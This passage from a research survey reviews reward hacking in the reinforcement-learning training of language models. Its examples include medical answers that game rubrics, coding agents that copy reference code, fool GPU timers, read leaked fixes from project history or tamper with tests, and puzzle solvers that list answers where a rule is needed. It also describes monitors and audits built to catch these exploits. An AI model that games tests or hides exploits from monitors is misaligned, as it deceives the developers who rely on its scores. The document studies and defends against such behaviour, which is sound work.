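With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. The two rewards stayed close when the strong judge was used. Policies of 14B and 32B parameters trained against the weak judge on medical prompts showed a similar climb of about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to small policies.

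HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, was a partly independent check. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. This is better evidence of over-optimization than DeepSeek's graph for R1, which compared a chat reward with programming scores, because here the reward and the outside test both concern medical answers.

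In 36% of the 53,447 incorrect credits, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In about 35%, the judge credited something the response had not stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

The evidence that a strong judge reduces exploitation is stronger than the evidence that some exploitation remains. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members each scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, so when the panel rejects a criterion that GPT-OSS-120B credited, the panel may be wrong. A judge may also credit a borderline criterion at one checkpoint and not at the next, even if the policy has learned nothing in between. The strong judge's steady rate of 15%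 to 28% probably includes some of this noise. The weak judge's rising rates, together with the falling HealthBench score, are much harder to explain as noise, although the team had the resources for only one run per setting.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a cheaper signal. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and had it write ten answers to each question. They then calculated how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric:

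gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question and rubric)]

The average is per token. The gap is usually negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with the rubric in view. In the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no useful signal to stop.

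This is a practical tool for choosing a checkpoint, but it treats answers written to the rubric as the ideal, so it can't reveal a bad rubric.

### When the rubric itself is the flaw

Mahmoud and colleagues next had the panel compare the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

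The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% depended on the response being correct or leaving something out. A policy can earn most of that credit by writing more. Medical responses became 2.8 times as long with the strong judge and 4.1 times as long with the weak one, and the number of incorrect claims also rose.

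In the comparison without the rubric, however, the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the original model's shorter responses, and no human raters confirmed the judges' preference. The trained model had improved on HealthBench, but that benchmark's rubrics also mostly reward responses for including content. The safest reading is that training made the model more thorough and less careful, and that the reward mainly measured thoroughness.

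Better-written rubrics could help with both kinds of flaw. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, ties each criterion to a single checkable claim, so a judge cannot overlook half of a criterion. It also adds separate criteria for common hallucinations and reasoning traps, though these catch only the mistakes that somebody thought to list.

### DeepSeekMath-V2's second grader

DeepSeek's proof verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws, and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. To train it, DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs and had mathematicians score a sample. The verifier's reward was

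format × (1 − |its score − the expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise.

Shao and colleagues noticed that the verifier could earn this reward in full on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, again using examples labelled by experts. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. The meta-verifier also produced those quality ratings, so they are not independent evidence.

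The policy that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score depends on how close the policy's grade for its own proof is to the verifier's, and on whether the second grader finds its analysis sound. If the format is correct and the analysis is sound whenever the two grades agree, the possible rewards at the extremes are:

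| Verifier's grade for the proof | Policy's grade for the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy therefore gets more reward for grading a flawed proof as flawed than for claiming it is correct. But the formula compares the policy's grade with the verifier's grade, not with the proof's actual correctness. If the verifier wrongly accepts a flawed proof and the policy also grades it as correct, the proof can still earn the full reward, so the honesty term adds no protection in that case.

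DeepSeek dealt with that danger by retraining the verifier as the policy improved. For each new proof, it generated many independent analyses and had the second grader check every reported flaw. If enough of the analyses giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If none of the reported flaws held up, the proof received a 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. If every analysis missed a flaw, the proof would still enter the training data labelled as correct.

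Human experts graded the final competition results, so they are the best evidence that the policy had learned more than how to get high scores from its verifier. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. These results also relied on a large search, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, so they reflect the verifier's usefulness for selecting proofs as well as for training the model.

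### Models that grade themselves

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) extends learned grading to hard-to-verify tasks in general. DeepSeek replaced reward models that output a single number, such as those in R1's last stage, with rubrics and a generative reward model, which reasons before it scores. The policy itself does the grading, and reinforcement learning trains it both to grade and to answer. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" and reports that the method needs few human annotations.

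This design addresses one of DeepSeek's old complaints, that a reward model falls behind as the policy changes, because the grader now changes with the policy. But it also creates a new risk, because a policy that has learned a false claim may write it and then credit it when grading. An outside panel like Mahmoud and colleagues' could detect such shared mistakes, which a rising reward would not reveal.

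Moonshot had described a similar arrangement for Kimi K2. According to Kimi, Moonshot's website for the model, K2 acts as its own critic and uses rubrics to give feedback on tasks without checkable answers, such as research reports. Nain's summary in *Kimi K2* adds that the critic ranks answers in pairs, and that Moonshot kept refining it during training with results from tasks that do have checkable answers. Those results give the critic an external reference, but how much this helps depends on whether skill at judging mathematics or code carries over to judging a report, which is far from certain.

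### How much of R1's warning survives

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a good counterexample to a blanket rule against learned rewards for reasoning. It also weakens the R1 paper's statement that a model-based process reward "inevitably" leads to reward hacking, but doesn't directly refute it, because the verifier scores whole proofs and doesn't need steps to be defined. The new system still had the overhead that DeepSeek had complained of, since it needed expert labels, a second grader and repeated retraining. DeepSeek accepted this because it had no easier way to check proofs.

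DeepSeek's warning still applies to an off-the-shelf judge that stays fixed while a policy trains against it. Zhao and colleagues' run collapsed under those conditions even though the judge was given the reference answer. The warning needs to be broader for medical advice and other open questions, because a policy can exploit gaps in the rubric even when the judge applies it well.

DeepSeek has kept investing in tasks with checkable results. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it concentrated on generating verifiable tasks and practice environments at scale and introduced no new post-training algorithm. It attributes nearly all of the model's post-training gains to these tasks and environments.

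## Reports from training coding agents in the open, 2025 to 2026

Many of the practice environments that developers now build are software projects, which they use to train coding agents. An agent repeatedly runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. It usually works in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the project's files and sometimes has internet access. A verifier then tests or times the code the agent has written.

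A model that answers a mathematics problem can affect its verifier only through the text of its answer. A coding agent may also be able to edit the tests, falsify the timing, or find a finished solution among the files or online. If it copies that solution, the code is correct and will pass even thorough tests, so developers have to examine how the agent got its answer to catch the copying.

### GPU programs that reused the reference code

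A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). In KernelBench, a public benchmark, a model receives working code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster kernel in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The grading program checks that both versions give matching outputs on random inputs, then compares their running times.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe how a group from Stanford University and the company Cognition AI trained Kevin-32B on 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel earned

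0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

and an incorrect one earned 0. In early experiments, a 7B model often submitted the reference code itself. Sometimes it copied the code outright. Sometimes it wrote a kernel that did not work and added a fallback that ran the PyTorch code when the kernel failed.

Under this formula a copy scores about 1.3, because it runs as fast as the reference. A real, correct kernel that takes twice as long scores only 0.8. Weak models also rarely wrote correct kernels, so a copy could be the only rollout in its group with any reward. Baronio and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization then reinforced the copies disproportionately, the same effect that gives one success in 16 an advantage of +3.87.

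The team switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, and gave a reward of 0 to any answer that contained PyTorch's ready-made layers, a fallback, or the do-nothing statement "pass". The stronger model used a subtler version of the exploit. On tasks that combine several operations, it rewrote the easy ones and left the slow one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch. The team then rejected every answer that used PyTorch's functional operators.

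They also found a flaw in the grading program, which ran the reference code just before the new kernel. The new kernel could receive the same block of memory, with the correct output still in it, and pass after computing only part of the answer. Running the new kernel first fixed this. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists an extreme case in which the kernel computes nothing.

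Baronio and colleagues gave examples of the exploits but did not report how often they occurred or what speed-ups the grading program recorded before the repairs. The paper's main result, a rise in average speed-up from 0.53 times the reference for QwQ-32B to 1.10 times for the finished Kevin-32B, does not measure the effect of the repairs.

### A timer that missed part of the work

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted how often one exploit occurred in *CUDA-L1*. The reward was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench's timer measured only the main stream. The policy learned to create extra streams, so the timer stopped before all the work had finished. Of 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) did this, and the average speed-up appeared to be 18-fold.

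The team changed the timer to wait for every stream. The paper now reports an average speed-up of 3.12 and a median of 1.42. The fall from 18 to 3.12 is only a rough measure of the exploit's effect, because the team also closed other loopholes.

The median is the better guide to a typical program, since a few very large gains, up to 120-fold, pull up the average. Some large gains are real, so developers can't identify cheating from the size of a speed-up alone. In one task, the reference code multiplied by a full matrix that was zero except on its diagonal. The policy's version skipped the zeros and ran 64 times as fast.

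Li and colleagues put their work on GitHub, where users spotted another exploit. Some programs returned a placeholder and postponed the calculation until the correctness check, which ran after the timer stopped. The team added a check that the output was an ordinary array of numbers with memory allocated to it. Other programs shrank the problem, or stored earlier results and returned them for new inputs. The stored results should have failed, but a few passed because the correctness check allowed small differences.

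Li and colleagues concluded that instructions in the prompt could not fix the timing exploit. Whenever the reward jumped during training, a second model examined the program alongside the three most similar cases from a database of known exploits. The team also capped each reward at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean so that no single success would dominate.

That cap may have less effect than it appears to, because the paper describes GRPO's usual normalization as happening after the capping. As with DeepSeek's language reward, normalization can give a small difference full weight again, so the cap weakens an exploit only when the other rewards in the group vary.

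### Published fixes within the agent's reach

To create repository-repair tasks, developers take a public software project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug. They give the agent a description of the bug and reward it if its repair passes tests. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. The original fix is usually still public in the project's later history, on GitHub, or in newer releases.

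The Chinese company Xiaomi found that the official SWE-bench containers still included later changes to the projects. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that when Xiaomi trained Qwen3-32B in such containers, it tended to earn rewards by looking at the later fix. The team tracked this by counting telltale commands in the rollouts. It then switched to corrected containers for testing, cleaned its own training containers in the same way, and reported that repeated checks found no reward hacking in its model.

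Counting the commands that read a project's history is a crude measure, because programmers often have good reasons to run them. *FrogNano* (2026) includes instructions for an LM judge to treat reading earlier changes as normal debugging and reading the later fix as a leak. According to the instructions, confusing the two is the most common cause of false alarms. *Coding or Cheating* (2026) also notes that commands that expose newer history are common in ordinary work.

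Deleting the later history may not stop agents from finding working code. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also recovered it from leftover build files and a second copy of the source. Alibaba's Qwen team removed the later history and the links to GitHub when it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open-weight model. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new exploits emerged late in training, as agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub or download its history again.

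The team kept internet access because agents also need it to read documentation and install packages. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a repository's address with a tool for network access, and told the agent why. After this, the average rollout grew from 50 turns to 130, and the team concluded from manual inspection that reward hacking was "effectively eliminated". The team did not report how often agents had used the exploits before the rule, or how many rollouts it inspected.

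### A monitor that lowered the benchmark score

The Qwen team gave much more detail in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team reviewed rollouts by Qwen-Turbo, another of its models, in environments where it had already removed several known leaks. The tests were passed by 60.0% of the rollouts.

| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate of those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
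| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the repair to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

The team took the below-average pass rates as a sign that cleaning the environments had made several exploits less effective. That is plausible, but agents may also tamper with tests mainly when they are stuck on a hard task, and then the pass rate would be low even if tampering helped. Since GRPO compares rollouts on the same task, it would be more informative to compare the pass rates of rollouts that retrieved a solution with those of other rollouts on that task.

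The team then added a monitor to the training. It checked each rollout's commands, network use, opened files and edits against a list of suspicious patterns, and penalized the matches. At regular intervals an LM reviewer read recent rollouts, and the team added any recurring new exploits to the list. The averages on three versions of SWE-bench were:

| Share of benchmark attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
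|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total is the sum of the two rows above it and the score a benchmark normally reports. By that score, the policy trained without the monitor looks almost 8 points better. SWE-bench was a held-out evaluation, but it did not expose the hacking because the same exploits worked there too. The paper's training curves also show that, without the monitor, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising while the share of passes without suspicious behaviour fell sharply late in the run.

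The 20-point gain in unflagged passes probably overstates how much the policy's programming improved. The calculation treats every flagged pass as a failure, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks without help. The same monitor supplied the training penalty and the final measurement, so any hacks the policy had learned to hide from it would count as unflagged passes. The LM reviewer makes this less likely, but a separate audit of the final rollouts would be better evidence.

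### Searching for leaks before training

Xiaomi looked for exploits before the final training runs for its next generation of models. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives five examples of agents finding published fixes, with excerpts from their reasoning. In one, the agent wrote, "Let me look for the fix. The issue is likely fixed in later versions." In another, the agent installed a newer release of the package it was supposed to repair and read the corrected code. The blocking rule for Qwen3-Coder-Next might miss this, because an agent can install a package without using a repository's address.

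Xiaomi restricted network access and deleted later history, build logs, compiled files and caches that might reveal the solution. It then had a separate agent search the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. The agent found many that the team had not seen in training, and each round of repairs exposed more. The team continued until the agent could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

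During training, an LM judge compared the rollouts on each task and reset the reward to 0 for any it confirmed had relied on a leaked answer. This penalizes the hack only if other rollouts in the group kept a positive reward. If 4 of the other 15 passed without a leaked answer, the mean reward is 0.25 and the hack gets an advantage of −0.25, before any further adjustment. If none did, all 16 rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, so the hack is neither reinforced nor discouraged.

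Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final runs of both MiMo-V2.6 models. This is one of the few published figures that cover a whole training run. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so a rate below 2% could still mean up to about 500 hacked rollouts per step. The figure also leaves out any hacks that the judge missed.

### Rates from a system that outsiders can run

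In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong recorded three kinds of exploit before they added defences. Agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the reference fix in 1.9%. The wide ranges are hard to interpret because the paper does not explain what varied. Some of the history reading may also have been ordinary debugging.

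They hid the history while the agent worked, restricted network access with a firewall the agent could not change, withheld the tests until grading, and undid any edits to test files. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a more general defence against tampering. The grading system copies only the agent's source code changes into a fresh container, then adds the hidden tests, so other changes in the agent's own container cannot affect the result.

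Du and colleagues also found that in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program itself applied the reference fix, so an agent could pass without repairing anything. Such a pass is a false positive, but the policy does not have to discover an exploit to get it. If every rollout on such a task passes, the main harm is wasted computation and an inflated training reward.

With the defences in place, the trained model's SWE-bench score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% with one agent program, and by 5.8 and 9.4 points with two others. Du and colleagues don't report exploit rates after adding the defences, and they caution that the defences cover only the exploits they had seen. But they released the training system, models and datasets, so outsiders could turn off one defence at a time and measure the effect.

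### What developers disclose and what they omit

All of these accounts describe the exploit and the repair. That is useful to other developers, who can check their own environments for the same flaw. The accounts differ more in the evidence they give about frequency and about repairs that did not work:

| Account | How often the exploits occurred | Change over training | Repairs that proved insufficient |
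|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | Not given | Not given | First set of format checks |
| Li and colleagues | 82 of 250 programs, for one exploit | Not given | Instructions in the prompt |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Not given | New exploits late in training | Removing later history and links |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Rates for seven behaviours, and totals with and without the monitor | Graphs | Cleaning the environments |
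| *MiMo-V2.6* | Below 2% in the final runs | Graph | Several rounds of cleaning |
| Du and colleagues | Rates before the defences | Not given | Not given |

These are among the fullest accounts. Shorter ones, such as the appendix to *Maco-RL*, list exploits and safeguards without rates. The Qwen team's experience suggests that an exploit may be rare at first and become common as the policy improves, so a rate from one point in training can also mislead. When developers report failed repairs, they usually mention them in passing while describing one that worked, so readers learn little about what each attempt achieved.

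Most of the releases do not include enough for outsiders to fill these gaps. The Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3-Coder-Next, and Xiaomi published a running log of the MiMo-V2.6 training. Of the teams behind the repository-repair accounts in the table, only Du and colleagues report releasing their models, data and training system together.

The accounts provide the least evidence on whether learning to exploit one environment changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. The Qwen results show that the behaviour carries over to benchmark tasks of the same kind, but not whether such a model would also take shortcuts when it writes a report or analyses data. Xiaomi offers some related evidence about code quality. Policies trained without the judge that compared rollouts increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings to suit the evaluation. Policies trained with the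 judge tended to write smaller and more precise repairs. Xiaomi did not publish counts for either group.

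## Outside researchers test open pipelines, 2026

In 2026, researchers outside the development teams used published models, training data and verifiers to look for reward hacking. They fed wrong answers to verifiers, repeated training runs with one part changed, and tested released checkpoints.

Some outside researchers studied flaws that developers had left by accident. Such studies show what real pipelines reward, but researchers must first establish which accepted answers are wrong. Others planted a flaw, so they knew which rollouts exploited it and could repeat the training without it. A planted flaw can show that a bad reward causes a certain behaviour, but it does not reliably indicate how often that behaviour arises in ordinary training, because the researchers decide how easy the exploit is to find.

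### Test suites that accept wrong repairs

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, audited 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, tried to write patches that would pass each task's tests without fixing the bug. The model received the bug report, the tests, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix (the repair the project had adopted).

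Rajan ran the patches in the tasks' own containers. When a patch passed, another model wrote a short program that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch and the reference fix gave different results on any of them. Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input the bug report describes |
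|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to training conditions, since a policy normally doesn't see the reference fix. The right-hand column is the safer estimate, because two good repairs can behave differently on inputs the bug report doesn't cover. Some exploits were blatant, though. One patch checked which function had called it and changed its behaviour only inside two tests. The tasks came from just two software projects, so the rates may not hold for the whole benchmark.

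The first version of the audit, in June 2026, gave a rate of 28.6%. Rajan lowered it after finding that, on three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks, the attacker's patch had passed only because it reproduced the reference fix. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" were correct fixes. An audit that counts every passing patch from an attacker as a false positive will therefore overstate the rate.

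Rajan also checked patches from SWE-smith, an open dataset whose developers fine-tuned a coding model on 5,016 agent rollouts with patches that had passed their tests. Of 873 patches that Rajan compared with the reference fixes, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the patches and judged 6.9% to be wrong. One of these checked for the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a stored table. The rate was 5.4% in R2E-Gym, another training set, and 2.3% in a sample from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces. Models made all these judgments, and a second reviewer agreed with the first only moderately on SWE-smith. Even a low rate matters because a model that imitates such patches learns the exploit without having to discover it.

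Repairing the tests was harder than finding the flaws. A model wrote 105 new tests to block the exploits, but 65 of them rejected the reference fix. In one run, an LM judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only 1. These results suggest that model-written tests need a filter like the one Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and that running the tests is a better check than using an LM judge.

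Developers who train on open environments also find flaws. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run. SWE-rebench V2 revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, SWE-Gym exposed the published fix through the project's history, and the MiMo coding environment contained reference solutions on a separate branch. These are leaks rather than weak tests, so Rajan's method, which looks for wrong patches, would not find them.

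### Testing a checker before training

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) proposed testing verifiers by fuzzing, a standard software technique in which a program generates many awkward inputs. Ray wrote deliberately buggy verifiers and a stricter version of each, then tested both on the same wrong answers.

| Verifier | Example of a planted bug | Wrong answers accepted by the buggy version |
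|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number anywhere in the response | 83.2% |
| Tool calls in JSON, a structured data format | Checks that the required fields exist, but not their values | 86.9% |
| Code | Accepts a program that merely prints the expected result | 55.7% |

The strict versions accepted none of the wrong answers. These percentages don't measure how often verifiers in use fail, because Ray chose both the bugs and the inputs. The method is more useful for finding which repair matters most. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the mathematics verifier's false positives from 100 of 120 wrong answers to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

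Ray also tried the method on real software. Math-verify, an open-source answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the text but the response did not mark it as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on whether the developer wants to require a marked final answer. A stricter checker based on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify.

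### Do leaky tests make a model worse?

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival views of how false positives affect training. On one view, training works despite them, and any hacking comes from the starting model. On the other, training amplifies the hacking. An audit can't determine which view is right, because it shows only which answers would earn a reward, not what a policy would learn from them.

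Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the question in July on MBPP, a public set of short Python problems that developers use for training. Each problem comes with about three tests, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred more. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main hypotheses and the standard for judging them before the experiment.

Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One arm used the original, leaky tests for reward, and the other used the extra tests. The leaky arm's reward was 8.37 points higher, but its score on 292 held-out problems was only 0.20 points lower. The upper bound on that second gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

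This null result about average ability is fairly convincing at this scale. Zhang scored the held-out problems with the kind of extra tests the other arm had trained on, which should, if anything, have made the leaky arm look worse.

Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that 47.6% were false positives, meaning the programs were truly wrong. Most of the others had failed for another reason, such as a faulty extra test or an invalid input. The share judged wrong had started at 69% and fell as the review identified more errors in the tests, so the hardened reward was also imperfect.

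About 15% of rewarded rollouts were false positives throughout the run, so the policy did not learn to produce more of these programs. On the problem where wrong programs persisted most, the 55 that Zhang confirmed were all different. None of the false positives showed signs of deliberate cheating, and untrained models made the same kinds of mistakes. These results fit the analysis by Rad and colleagues, which predicts that wrong answers will not become dominant at this level of verifier error.

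A quick check before training also predicted on which problems the model would often be rewarded for wrong answers. Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems the check flagged, 45.9% of later rewarded rollouts were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed the same pattern in where false positives occurred. Neither showed growth over 800 steps, although the test on Meta's model could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether stronger models would show growth, since all three models tested had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer and may have been too weak to find exploits, as Huang and colleagues suspected of their own policy.

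### Rating Olmo 3's answers to constraint prompts

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rated how well models answered prompts with checkable constraints, which Ai2 had not done for Olmo 3. Their paper, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, covers three pairs of released checkpoints, each with one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. One of the researchers had also worked on Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

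In all three pairs, the later checkpoint satisfied more of IFBench's constraints but, according to an LM judge, answered the underlying request less well. This flaw came from a published training recipe, where nobody had planted it, and its apparent effect remained in models that anyone can download.

Yoon and colleagues trained five model setups, including Tülu 3 8B, on Ai2's constraint data. On average, the share of prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale. As with Pyatkin and colleagues' ratings, some of the lost quality could come from satisfying awkward constraints. But quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model had satisfied the constraints both before and after training, so satisfying more constraints can't explain the whole decline.

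A stronger KL penalty was a poor fix, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. In a 1.7B Qwen model, a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05 kept quality at its original level but raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Yoon and colleagues instead gave a small bonus to responses that the original model rated as probable given the request alone. Without an upper limit on the bonus, the policy wrote long, repetitive text, which is highly predictable, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. With the limit, average quality stayed at 4.59 across the five setups, and about 43% of the gain in constraint satisfaction remained.

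The contrast with Zhang's result probably comes from how consistent each flaw is across prompts. MBPP's weak tests accept different mistakes on different problems, so no single habit earns reward on all of them. A constraint checker never tests whether a response answers the user's question, so a policy can neglect the question throughout training without losing reward.

### A list in place of a rule

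Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested another flaw that applies to every prompt. They used logic puzzles in which a model reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that decides which ones go east, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The model can instead list each train's direction (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west). A verifier that checks only whether the directions are right accepts both kinds of answer.

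To tell a rule from a list of names, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

The researchers then trained two copies of the Olmo 3 7B Think checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, using Ai2's published pipeline. The runs differed only in the verifier. With the verifier that accepted lists, the training reward and the score with renamed trains rose together until about step 250. After that, the training reward kept climbing while the other score levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

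Only the verifier differed between conditions, which is strong evidence that it caused the shortcut, although each condition had only one run. The result does not show that Ai2's own rewards contained this flaw, because Helff and colleagues supplied the puzzles and the verifier.

Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to released models. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano used the shortcut on 368, GPT-5 mini at high effort on 83, and GPT-5 on 4. Olmo 3 7B and 32B never used it, but Olmo 3.1 32B used it on 13. The researchers attribute that change to Ai2's longer reinforcement-learning run. This is plausible, but the newer model also solved only 81% of the easiest puzzles, compared with 99% for Olmo 3 32B, so its use of shortcuts was not the only thing that changed. The comparison with OpenAI's models is weaker still, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI had trained them.

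### Scoring every rollout against the truth

The renamed puzzles gave Helff and colleagues a check on the answers that the training reward did not provide. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary to detect when a verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If all the accepted answers were correct, the rewards would be identical and the policy would train in exactly the same way, so no analysis of the rewards, probabilities and updates alone can distinguish the two situations. Someone who knows the subject can distinguish them by reading the answers, using knowledge that did not come from the verifier.

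In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every rollout. A small program decides whether to allow or block a request, based on ten features such as the user's role and the target domain. The policy has to explain the decision by naming the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered for each one.

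Apart from small penalties, the true reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P (precision) is the share of the named features that mattered and R (recall) is the share of the necessary features that the explanation named. Suppose exactly three features matter and an explanation names eight, including those three. Then R is 1, P is 3/8, and the true reward is about 0.55. A weaker verifier that asks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision would give this explanation full marks.

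The researchers trained a 4B model for 150 steps with the exact reward and with several flawed ones. Its true score before training was 0.731. Where the table has two scores, they come from two random seeds:

| Training reward | True score after training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | The model learned the task |
| Are the named features enough? | 0.667, 0.639 | It padded its answers with irrelevant features |
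| Recall only | 0.692 | It also padded its answers |
| Is the decision right? | 0.714 | Nearly every rollout earned the same reward, so it learned little |
| Exact, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise weakened the learning |
| Based on an outdated program missing one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| Features identified by an LM judge | 0.865 | No clear harm |

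Under the "enough features" reward, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on held-out requests while the true score fell to 0.667. The number of named features also rose, which shows that the model exploited the reward by naming more of them.

The LM judge did well at a limited task. It only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program then calculated the score. The result comes from one run and is weak evidence about judges that must assess an answer's quality directly.

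Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. Verifiers that made many ranking errors and scored too high led to padding. In a second implementation, the "enough features" reward again lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, seven of them clearly. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

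The hacked model also padded its explanations of 14 real access policies. It got the highest average F₁ of any model tested, 0.779, because naming almost everything raised its recall to 0.965, even though its precision tied for the lowest.

### Whether learning to cheat spreads

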